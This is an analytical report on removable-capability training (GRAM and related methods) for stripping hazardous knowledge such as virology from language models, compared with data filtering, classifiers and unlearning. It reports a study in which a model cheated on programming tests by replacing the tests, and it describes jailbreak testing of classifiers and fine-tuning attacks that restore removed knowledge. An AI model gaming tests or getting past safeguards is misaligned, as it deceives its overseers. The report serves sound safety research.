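The GRAM experiments used data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text, and then averages its gradients with the others. Frontier models are too big for one GPU, so developers also divide each model across many, which could make routing less efficient. If one group of GPUs has virology text and another has general text, the first has more work and the second must wait. Also, if only one GPU in eight has virology text, dividing by eight to average the gradients shrinks the virology module's gradient, although AdamW would offset much of this. These are guesses based on how such systems work, and only a test on a real cluster could show how much these effects matter.

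Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their learned routers could send virology tokens to general experts, which would then learn virology. GRAM has no learned router, and Shilov and colleagues say they tested only simpler architectures. Developers also commonly train routers to spread tokens evenly, which makes it harder to reserve an expert for a rare subject. One possible design would leave the mixture as it is and add GRAM's modules beside it, switching each module on or off according to the label. The shared experts and the router would then need to be frozen in the same way as GRAM's core block.

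Some parts of the work look easier. In a test at 100 million parameters, GRAM performed about the same when Roland and colleagues built its modules as LoRA adapters instead of extra feed-forward blocks, so a developer could reuse much of its existing adapter software. GRAM also worked with the learning rates and batch sizes that the researchers had chosen for ordinary models, which spares a developer an expensive search for new settings.

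### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether reinforcement learning and instruction tuning (training a text predictor on example conversations) would strengthen or erode the separation.

Later training could erode the separation if the example conversations include virology while the virology module is off, because the shared weights then have to learn it. The developer would in effect be carrying out the fine-tuning attack that researchers use to test removal. Reinforcement learning adds another route, because the model trains on its own text. With the virology module on, its answers could contain virology, and updates based on those answers could copy some of it into the shared weights. But if the module is on and can still learn, absorption might instead direct most of the new virology into it.

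Freezing the shared weights would protect the separation but would probably hurt performance, as it did with BAR's separately trained experts.

A developer must also decide which modules to switch on during this training. If all are on, the shared weights may come to depend on them, as happened in pretraining on the children's stories when a module was always on for general text. If all are off, the modules may no longer work well once the shared weights have changed. Training every profile separately would avoid both problems but lose some of the savings from a single run. Switching modules on at random, as GRAM does in pretraining, seems the obvious first thing to try.

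The closest evidence from 2026 is the reward-hacking study, though it starts from an ordinary pretrained model. Ward and colleagues froze that model and added two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. Both were on while the model attempted the puzzles. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the adapter to be deleted, and all other attempts updated both. They also trained the model on separate programming problems that offered no chance to cheat, with the adapter to be deleted switched off, so that the remaining adapter would work alone.

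Before the researchers deleted the adapter, the model cheated by replacing the test in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterward, it almost never cheated, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version where cheating was impossible. When they deleted the same adapter without having routed anything to it, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so removing the cheating depended on the routing. In a second test, they trained the larger Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models' programming work, some of which included cheating. The routed model never cheated, even with prompts meant to provoke cheating, and solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings.

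These results show that routing can work during later training, at sizes above the largest GRAM model. They also suggest that a developer could protect a model built for removal by freezing all its pretrained weights, teaching it to follow instructions through new adapters, and routing any virology conversations into an adapter that can be deleted. But a habit like cheating on a test may be easier to isolate than a body of knowledge like virology. The developer would also have to label the conversations by subject, which would extend the labelling work beyond pretraining.

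### Requests that nobody planned for

A developer can delete only the modules it thought to create. If a new kind of cyberattack becomes a concern after training, or a court orders the removal of one publisher's articles, a GRAM model may have no matching module. A module can also be too broad. Deleting the virology module to remove one dangerous technique would also remove the model's other knowledge of virology.

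The developer would then have to retrain the model or use post-hoc unlearning, which can damage related knowledge. When Ghosal and colleagues tried two unlearning methods on single Wikipedia articles, the model lost facts found in similar articles about as fast as it lost the target facts.

More modules would cover more removal requests, but no developer could create one for every source. If each of Wikipedia's 6 million articles had 100 neurons of its own, every layer would need 600 million. NULLs avoids this by letting articles share neurons, and the developer can remove any article later without having predicted the request.

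This works best for requests to remove a particular source. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that demands the removal of an investigation into a company's environmental violations. The model should lose details found only in that investigation, such as the names of whistleblowers, and keep its knowledge of environmental law. In their Wikipedia test, switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article and had almost no effect on facts that appeared in several articles.

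Those shared facts survive removal, which is a weakness when the subject is dangerous. A developer could in principle combine the two designs, using modules for the dangers it foresees and source-specific neurons for takedown requests. Nobody has tested the combination, and every document would need both a subject label and a source label.

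## Whether the cost shrinks as models grow

The loss in general performance does not clearly shrink as models grow. In the widest study so far, it was small at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal appeared to work better in larger models, which fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects and regained less of that ability after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. But both trends partly reflect how the researchers measured them, and frontier models use more than 10,000 times as much training compute as the largest model in the study.

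### GRAM at seven sizes

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes on the same kind of text as their 800-million-parameter model. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of compute according to the 2022 Chinchilla study. At each size they also trained an ordinary model, a model with adapters, and a filtered model trained only on general text and virology. The four specialist subjects combined always had 1% as much text as the core data.

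The compute figures below again assume six operations per parameter for each token. The last two columns also follow from the published settings.

| Parameters | Core tokens | Training compute (operations) | Tokens per specialist subject | One module, relative to the ordinary model | Attacker's sample, relative to the subject's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 million | 1.2% | 22% |
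| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 million | 3.0% | 10% |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 10 million | 4.5% | 5% |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 20 million | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 101 million | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 249 million | 7.0% | 0.2% |

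The published trends cover only one capability profile, which keeps virology and removes cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The summary on the Alignment Science Blog describes the widening gap as one in virology, but this profile keeps virology. The forget ratio is an average over the three removed subjects, so one of them could have followed a different trend. Roland and colleagues present the results in a chart without a table of values, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its size.

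### General performance

The core ratio stayed close to 1 at every model size for GRAM, filtering and adapters. This is good news for developers, but the cost was so small to begin with that the study could hardly have detected it shrinking.

A rough estimate shows why. Let *f* be the share of the training text that belongs to isolated subjects, and *p* the probability that this text updates the shared weights. The shared weights then miss a share (1 − *p*)*f* of their updates. If specialist text teaches general language about as well as other text does, the core ratio should be about

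$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{core}} \approx 1 - (1-p)\,f$$

The estimate is close to the measured ratios for the children's stories. With *f* at one twelfth and *p* at 0.3, it gives 0.94, the ratio Roland and colleagues measured. With *f* at one fifth, it gives 0.86, and they measured about 0.88. In the scaling study, specialist text made up around 3% of the training data after oversampling. If *p* was 0.5, as in their main experiment on dual-use data, the expected ratio is about 0.98.

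Chance differences between runs could easily hide a change in a 2% cost. In the children's-story experiment, the published error margin implies a standard deviation of about 0.017 between single GRAM runs. Larger runs probably vary less, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so there are no error margins for the sizes that matter most for extrapolation.

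The training code also changed at the largest size. Below 5 billion parameters, GRAM used a simpler method of accumulating gradients, which lowers its scores. At 5 billion, it used the better method, which the ordinary model used at every size. Any improvement in GRAM's core ratio between 2 billion and 5 billion parameters could therefore come from the change in code rather than the increase in size.

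The change had a more visible effect on virology, the retained subject. Roland and colleagues kept the extra sampling of specialist text at 5 billion parameters, although the better accumulation had made it unnecessary there, and the virology score jumped above the trend. They call the result anomalous and mark their guess at the correct value with a dotted line. The jump is therefore not good evidence that larger models keep specialist knowledge better.

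GRAM's extra computation took up a larger share of training compute as models grew. Its modules were always about a tenth as wide as the core block, but feed-forward blocks make up a larger part of bigger models, so each module grew from 1.2% of the ordinary model's size to 7%. If a module was on for about 23% of training, as in the main 800-million-parameter experiment, the overhead rose from 0.3% to 1.6% of training compute, and it should level off near there. To reduce it, a developer would have to make the modules grow more slowly than the rest of the model, which the study did not try.

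### How complete the removal is

The forget ratio fell as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject consists mostly of learning ordinary language, which it can learn just as well from general text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further progress on nuclear physics comes from learning the physics itself, and it loses more when the specialist text is removed.

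This would explain why the filtered models showed the same trend. The ordinary model had increasingly more specialist knowledge than the other models as size increased, but GRAM did not become better at removing capabilities. If it had, its forget ratio would have fallen relative to the filtered model's. Instead, the two stayed close at every size, which also means that GRAM did not fall behind filtering as the models grew, as it could have.

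The compute ratio may also exaggerate the trend, because the same relative gap in loss gives a lower ratio on a flatter curve. On the kind of curve Roland and colleagues fit, a loss 3% above the ordinary model's gives a ratio of about 0.74 if the exponent is −0.10, and 0.66 if it is −0.07. If the curves were flatter for larger models, the forget ratio would have fallen even if the relative gap in loss had stayed the same. A table of raw losses would show how much of the trend this accounts for.

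For someone worried about misuse, the more important limitation is that the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge on the blog that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ratio would have to fall enormously to change this. Even at a forget ratio of 0.01, the 5-billion-parameter model would do as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model of its size trained on 1 billion tokens. The 50-million-parameter model was trained on about that much text in total, and larger models learn more from the same text.

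A sufficiently capable model might also work out the missing knowledge itself. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could do this or keep learning after release. The reply was that it would, because a model that must first read millions of tokens of virology needs much more computation than one that already knows the subject, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for such prompts. The argument about computation seems right, though the obstacle shrinks as computation gets cheaper. Monitoring doesn't help once the developer has published the weights.

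### Recovery by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a removed subject restored much of the lost performance in the smallest models but little in the largest, where the ratio after this attack was close to the ratio before it. The filtered models showed the same pattern.

At every model size, the simulated attacker had the same 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens. That equaled about 22% of the text on the subject that the ordinary model was trained on at 50 million parameters, and 0.2% at 5 billion. The attacker therefore had to restore about a hundred times as much learning with the same material. Roland and colleagues say they expected the trend for this reason.

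Whether that makes the test unfair depends on the attacker. A fixed sample is realistic for someone who has only a small private collection of laboratory notes, because the collection stays the same whatever the size of the model. But the specialist text in these experiments came largely from public collections of papers and code, and a determined attacker could download much more of it. The attack program could read its sample up to 200 times, so a lack of varied text probably limited it more than a lack of compute.

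Most attackers also need only enough knowledge for a particular task and don't have to match an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model. A larger model starts closer to that level of knowledge and usually learns faster from each example, so an attacker might need less text to reach the same absolute level in a larger model, even as the compute ratio after the attack falls. Roland and colleagues did not measure this.

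### Leakage from unlabelled text

Larger models may also cope better with missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained SGTM models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters on the English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish unlabelled. At each size they measured leakage, which expresses the earlier comparison with an ordinary model as a fraction:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

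A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from every token the filter misses. SGTM's leakage was far lower and fell as the models grew, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled. At 64 million parameters, leakage was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

The reserved part had 64 neurons and one attention head per layer in every model. Its share of the feed-forward neurons fell from 12.5% in the smallest model to about 3% in the largest, yet less Spanish leaked. This suggests that a reserved part can absorb unlabelled text without growing in proportion to the model. It might still have to grow if a developer also wants the full model to be good at the subject.

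However, the amount of leaked text can grow even as the percentage falls. The training text grew about eightfold between the smallest and largest models, so the leakage rate would have to fall more than eightfold for the equivalent number of leaked tokens to fall. Research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful documents in the training data, found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Shilov and colleagues conclude from this that larger models need more accurate filters. The same reasoning applies to the text that leaks through SGTM.

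Spanish is also easier to isolate than a scientific subject because it has its own vocabulary. The experiment also doesn't show whether SGTM's penalty on general knowledge shrinks as models grow, and Shilov and colleagues report that penalty at only one size, 254 million parameters.

### Why the cost might fall

Neurons set aside for virology can't be used for general text, and a small model has fewer to spare than a large one. If the amount of specialist knowledge worth storing grows more slowly than the model, a developer can reserve a smaller share of a larger network. SGTM's leakage results fit this idea, but GRAM's results can't be used to test it because its modules grew along with the core.

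Isolation might also interfere less with learning in larger models. As a model gets better at general language, more of what it can still learn from a virology paper is facts about viruses. These facts do little for its performance on other text, so keeping them out of the shared weights does less harm. The widening gap on removed subjects is indirect evidence for this, since it suggests that general text can't supply the specialist knowledge. It doesn't prove that specialist text adds little to general performance.

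Adapters provide some further support. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a subject late in training damaged what a model had already learned, so they would have expected adapters to have a lower core ratio than filtering. In the scaling study the two ratios stayed close, and the researchers conclude that separating, ordering or mixing the text made little difference in their setting. They add that this might change with more specialist text, or if the model were trained on the same text several times.

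### Why the cost might rise

A larger model might reuse more of what it learns. A small model trained on a paper about viral evolution may pick up little beyond its vocabulary, while a large one may also learn something about statistics or experimental design that helps with many other subjects. Isolating the paper would then keep more out of the large model's shared weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of training on artificial languages before real text, cites a 2023 report that models begin to learn complex facts and structures at around 3 billion parameters. Only one of the seven GRAM models is larger than that, and unlike the others, it was trained only once and with a changed method.

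Developers could also want to isolate much more than 1% of the text. According to the same study, they now often finish pretraining with shorter stages that give more weight to carefully chosen, high-quality text. This text may include a lot of science and code. Developers also use synthetic text from other models, which can mix several subjects in one document. By the estimate above, isolating 20% of the text with *p* at 0.5 would lower the core ratio to about 0.90, regardless of model size.

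That figure is too pessimistic for a narrow subject such as virology. Biology made up 4% of the Wikipedia text used by Shilov and colleagues, and they think a real developer would need to remove a smaller share. The figure is more realistic for cybersecurity, where the useful skill comes from a wide range of programming text. The subject's breadth will probably affect the cost more than the model's size.

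Reinforcement learning is harder to assess. Frontier models acquire part of their ability this way, and skills such as planning an experiment or debugging a program could form in the shared weights even if pretraining kept the subjects apart. A developer might then have to isolate some of this training too, and lose more of the model's general skill. Ward and colleagues routed updates in models with 135 million, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but they used different tasks at each size, so their results don't show whether the cost of routing rises or falls with model size.

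### The distance to a frontier model

The largest GRAM model took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Training run | Operations | Relative to the largest GRAM model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GRAM model | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1/10,000 |
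| Largest GRAM model | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13,000 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 170,000 |

The GRAM study covers a range of about 10,000-fold in compute, but a prediction for Llama 3.1 405B would have to extend the trend by at least that factor again. Roland and colleagues say they have not verified whether the trends continue at that scale.

A slow, steady fall in the core ratio would be manageable. If the ratio fell by 0.005 for every tenfold increase in compute, it would fall by 0.02 over the range of the study, which would be easy to miss with single runs. It would fall by about another 0.02 over the next 13,000-fold increase in compute, and the cost would still be only a few percent. An abrupt change is a greater risk for a frontier developer. For example, a new ability might depend on combining subjects, and trends among small models would not predict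 it.

Even if the overhead stays at a constant percentage of training compute, the amount of extra compute grows as training runs get larger. One percent of Grok 4's estimated training compute would be enough to train the largest GRAM model more than 1,600 times.

Frontier models differ from the models in GRAM's experiments in more than size. Many are mixtures of experts, which the experiments did not cover. Developers also often train a model on far more text than is compute-optimal for its size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 in the GRAM study. Such a model has much less spare capacity, so narrowing its core to make room for modules could reduce its performance more than it would in a compute-optimal model.

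### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would vary model size and the share of isolated text separately. A developer could train models of 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, and define the isolated subjects to cover 1%, 5% or 20% of it. Every model would use the same gradient accumulation and sampling methods. Repeated runs at the smaller sizes would show how much the results vary by chance.

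If the core ratio at a 20% share rose steadily with model size, the cost would really be shrinking. If the ratio held steady at a 1% share but fell at 20%, only narrow subjects would be safe to isolate. The researchers would also need separate scores for neighbouring subjects such as immunology.

Researchers could measure removal in absolute terms by giving every model the same exam on the removed subject. They could then fine-tune each model, using both a fixed sample and one that grows with the training data, and record how many tokens it needs to reach a fixed score. Repeating the measurements after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would show whether the results apply to a finished assistant.

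The largest size would need seven models: one ordinary model, plus a filtered and a routed model for each of the three shares. Training all seven, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens each, would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Most university groups don't have that much computing power, but it is about a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and less than 1% of the estimated total for Grok 4.

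## The safeguards developers already use, and what they cost

Developers can already keep dangerous knowledge from users who shouldn't have it by filtering the training data, screening conversations with classifiers, altering the finished model, or giving different customers different access. Most of these methods now take little computing power, so saving compute is a poor reason to adopt removable modules unless a developer wants several filtered models. A stronger reason is that deleting a module actually removes the knowledge from one version of the model while another version keeps it. Adapters on a filtered base model can do the same with fewer changes to training, which makes them the closest alternative.

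### Leaving the text out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep out biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and flags it if at least two appear. A small language model trained as a classifier then processes the flagged documents to determine which to remove.

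The word list flags too many harmless documents to be used without the classifier. On a test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the documents on the unwanted subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. That share is probably lower in ordinary training text, where such documents are rarer. Used alone, the list removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Adding the classifier, set to remove only documents it scored as more likely than not to be hazardous, reduced this to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, the list alone would discard about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one.

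Even so, the cruder filter did little visible damage. The model trained on text filtered only by the word list averaged 55.5% on four general tests, against 56.1% for the unfiltered model. The best filtered model averaged 57.9%, but nearly all of its lead came from one test of guessing the last word of a passage, so the lead is weak evidence that filtering helps. On questions about hazardous biology with no answer options in the prompt, the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, where chance is 25%. But the unfiltered model scored only 36%, so there was not much knowledge to remove.

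Building and running the filter took 0.83% as many operations as training the model. About 70% of those operations went into preparing the classifier, mostly to have a bigger model write and label examples. This preparation need not grow with the training run.

Filtering looks more demanding when measured in machine time instead of operations. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. If the developer had to reserve all 80 GPUs throughout, filtering used 18% as much machine time as training. The count of operations also leaves out work that runs on ordinary processors, such as searching for words. However, a developer can reuse the filtered text for later models.

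Filtering has also withstood much more fine-tuning than GRAM has been tested against. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers (some 150 million tokens, each seen twice). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. GRAM did about as well as filtering against an attacker with only half a million tokens per subject, but nobody has shown that it would do so in this larger test.

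O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about their result because anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000, and it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

Anthropic also tried filtering in 2025, when it removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Roland and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that filtering is highly effective, but Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument because each set of capabilities requires a separate training run. GRAM avoids these separate runs and also performed better than filtering when labels were missing.

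O'Brien and colleagues mention, only in a footnote, a cheaper way to get two levels of access from a filtered model. Their filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. This is a weakness if anyone can download the model's weights, but a company that runs the model on its own servers could connect it to a restricted library of virology papers and open the library only to vetted users. This approach would need one training run and no modules.

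It is uncertain how well this would work for a virologist. Each passage in the test was an abstract in which a non-expert could easily find the answer, whereas planning an experiment may require knowledge spread over hundreds of papers. A module holds what the model has learned from all of them. Neither research group has compared a filtered model plus a library with a GRAM model whose virology module is on, though the comparison would be useful.

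### Screening prompts and answers

A classifier is meant to keep restricted knowledge from reaching the user without removing it from the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic developed. Its designers write a list of permitted and restricted subjects, called a constitution, and a language model generates examples of each. The designers then train two classifiers on these examples, one to check prompts and another to check answers. The second rescores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

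The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on the Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, the model with classifiers blocked over 95% of attempted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without them. The best-known evidence of their strength comes from a different version, a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. In more than 3,000 hours of testing that prototype, outside participants failed to find a universal jailbreak (one method that reliably gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field).

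Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute needed for screening. They first replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then added a light check before it, so that the exchange classifier runs only on suspicious conversations. In the final system, the light check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already calculates while writing its answer.

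| System | Compute (older system = 100) | Share of production requests refused | Serious breaches per 100,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

Most of the last saving follows from simple arithmetic. If the first check costs *c*₁ per conversation, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *r* of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

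$$c = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With the large classifier's compute, *c*₂, set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe uses almost no compute. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The final system, which screens with a probe, passed on 5.5% of traffic, so it used about 0.055, or one eighth as much compute as the third system.

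The 3.5% in the table is a share of the compute used by the older classifiers, not of the compute needed to run the model. If those classifiers added about 24% to the model's compute, like the 2025 version, the new system would add a little under 1%. This conversion is rough because the classifiers and the models they guarded were not the same. Still, the increase is about as small as GRAM's extra training compute, so the compute needed to run classifiers is no longer a strong argument for deleting capabilities.

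Refusals have also fallen, from 0.38% of requests in the 2025 study to 0.05%, though not because of the probe. The older system in the 2026 comparison already refused only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.05% would be 5,000 refusals. Some of the refused requests would presumably be dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower than 0.05%.

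An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a higher rate for scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In a hypothetical case, 0.05% of all requests are refused, and all of those refusals are in biology and chemistry. If those subjects made up 1% of requests, 5% of their requests would be refused. The rate might be much higher for a researcher who works on pathogens.

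For most users, deleting a capability could be worse than screening requests with a classifier. A classifier checks each request separately, so a student can still ask how a vaccine works. Deleting the virology module makes the model worse at virology for everyone who uses that version, including the student, who sees no refusal but may get a vaguer or less accurate answer. Deletion would spare legitimate researchers the classifier's refusals only if the developer vetted the researchers and gave them the module, perhaps with looser classifiers.

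A more basic weakness of classifiers is that the knowledge stays in the model. In 198,000 test queries, participants found one serious breach of the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the oldest system's breach rate, they would have found between three and four serious breaches, so the improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very few cases. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort.

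Successful attacks often make the model less capable, which offers some protection. Two attacks of the kind that worked against the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the loss varies by attack, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage.

Software faults can also undermine a classifier. During the 2025 tests, a bug in the surrounding system let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A model without the relevant weights would have had less to reveal. Classifiers also cannot replace deletion or filtering in open models, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot require users to run a classifier with them.

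### Altering a finished model

Post-hoc unlearning is attractive because the developer can train normally and decide later what to remove. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM experiment, the MaxEnt method ran for 2,000 steps per capability profile, compared with roughly 23,000 updates in pretraining. Each profile also needed its own search for two settings, the learning rate and the weight given to preserving wanted knowledge. These searches add work, but the total is still far less than another pretraining run.

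MaxEnt at first seemed to work at this size, because the model performed poorly on the removed subjects. Fine-tuning then restored most of what had been removed, as it had in the children's-story experiment.

Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble how a model internally handles an unwanted subject without changing how it handles others. It matched filtering in most tests of what the model would say. But when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology, the protection quickly failed. The filtered models did not change. A business that adapted an open model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

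Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering. It made the model bad at using hazardous biology even when the prompt supplied it, which filtering cannot do. The two methods worked better together than either did alone, although no combination withstood every attack. A developer could probably combine circuit breaking with deleted modules in the same way. Deletion would provide lasting protection, and circuit breaking would cover information that users supply in the prompt.

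### Adapters, the closest rival

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, adapters had about the same compute ratios as GRAM on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. On the retained subjects, both did better than filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM gained from learning four specialist subjects together, while each filtered model learned at most one. That can't explain the adapters' result, because each adapter trained alone on a base that had seen none of the other subjects. The adapters more likely did better because each subject received extra capacity and training, which may also have helped GRAM.

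In the test at 100 million parameters, the results depended mainly on whether the removable parts were trained alongside the rest of the network or after the base was finished. Under either schedule, it made little difference whether those parts were extra neurons or low-rank adapters.

The experiment was also kind to the second schedule. Adapter training takes compute away from the base, and the amount depends on how much specialist text there is. If specialist text makes up a share *f* of the data and each batch of it comes with ρ batches of general text as rehearsal, the adapters use about

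$$f\,(1 + \rho)$$

of the budget. In the children's-story experiment, *f* was about one twelfth and ρ was 2, so the adapters took a quarter of the training. That would explain the base's weaker general performance there. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, *f* was only about 1% and ρ was 1, so the adapters took between 2% and 3%. A developer that wanted to isolate a broad subject might find itself closer to the first case, unless it used less rehearsal or paid for more training.

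Roland and colleagues also question whether low-rank adapters have enough capacity. Earlier research found that they learn less than full training when there is a lot to learn. Each subject here had only 40 million tokens, which the model read once. A frontier developer might have billions of tokens on cybersecurity, and adapters might learn less from them than full training would.

GRAM's clearest advantage is for users who need several subjects at once, because its modules combine better than adapters do. The modules worked well together even though GRAM was never trained with all four switched on.

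The difference may come partly from the way adapters combine. Each adapter in the experiment changes both matrices of a feed-forward block. If *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the changes that adapter *i* makes to the first and second matrices, then with several adapters on, the block's output is

$$y = \Big(W_2 + \sum_i B_i\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\big(W_1 + \sum_i A_i\big)\,x\Big)$$

When both adapters are on, the virology adapter's change to the second matrix acts on neurons that the cybersecurity adapter has altered, a combination that neither was trained with. GRAM's modules have their own neurons, and the block adds their outputs. Later layers still receive an unfamiliar mixture, so this difference can't be the full explanation. One could test the explanation by building GRAM from adapters, as in the experiment at 100 million parameters, and switching them all on.

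The weakness may matter less in practice than in the comparison. Four subjects have 11 combinations of two or more, and few developers would sell them all. If a biosecurity laboratory needs virology and cybersecurity together, the developer can train one adapter on both. This costs little compared with pretraining, but the developer has to know in advance which combinations its customers want.

Adapters are also much easier to introduce for a company with an established way of building models. The developer would filter the base model's training data in the ordinary way and wouldn't have to change how the training program updates weights. Fine-tuning adapters is routine, and the developer could do it after the base model had learned to follow instructions, which would avoid some of the uncertainty about later training. The developer could even add a subject after finishing the base model,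 provided that subject had been kept out of it.

A developer with accurate labels, narrow subjects and a few well-defined customers would probably choose adapters. GRAM becomes more attractive if many labels are missing, if customers need unpredictable combinations, or if there is more specialist text than adapters can learn.

### Different access for different customers

In 2026 the leading developers vary users' access to capabilities mainly through safeguards and vetting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the most powerful cybersecurity features.

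In July 2026, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Roland and colleagues criticised tiered access as too coarse, since a user gets either all of a model's capabilities or a model that is weaker at everything. That is a fair objection to offering some customers a large model and others a small one. It applies less to one model with two sets of safeguards, because users of the restricted version keep the model's general ability. Roland and colleagues also object that such safeguards leave the underlying knowledge in the model and need retuning for every release, and this objection still holds.

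Deletion would let Fable and Mythos differ in the knowledge they contain as well as in the topics they cover. If Anthropic removed a virology module from Fable, a failure of Fable's classifiers would expose less information. The company would still need the classifiers for other subjects and for information that users supply. It would also keep the module for Mythos, so deletion would not protect against theft of the complete model. Fable's ordinary users would lose some legitimate help with biology, a loss that the present arrangement largely avoids.

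Deletion would probably add less to OpenAI's restrictions on Astra. The public version could do without specialist security knowledge, but finding software flaws depends on general programming skill, which OpenAI could hardly delete. Classifiers can screen what a user asks the model to do with that skill, so they would remain the main safeguard for cybersecurity even if removable modules worked perfectly.

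## Whether developers would adopt it without being required to

As of mid-November 2026, no frontier developer appears to have put removable modules into a product, and companies that sell access to closed models have little reason to do so soon. They can already use classifiers and vetting to sell restricted capabilities to selected customers, so building for removal would mean a lot of work for a modest commercial gain. This is now a bigger obstacle than the measured loss in performance. Developers that publish their weights have more to gain because they can't enforce classifiers after release, and some have already started removing dangerous material from their training data.

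### Who has built such a model

All the models published so far are research projects. Two of GRAM's eleven researchers work at Anthropic, and the company helped supply computing power for the scaling experiments, but it still says publicly that no production model uses the method and that one may never do so. AE Studio, the company that led the work, has published the code, so other developers could try the method.

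FlexOlmo, an open research model, comes closest to a released model with removable parts. Its developers wanted to give data owners control, so they designed it so that an organisation could train an expert on private text without sharing the text, and could withdraw the expert later. It is far less capable than frontier models.

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave modular training some public support. In a statement on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, he wrote that there may be promising ways to make them safer and cited the research with AE Studio as an example. He didn't commit Anthropic to using it, and Anthropic's main products are not open-weight.

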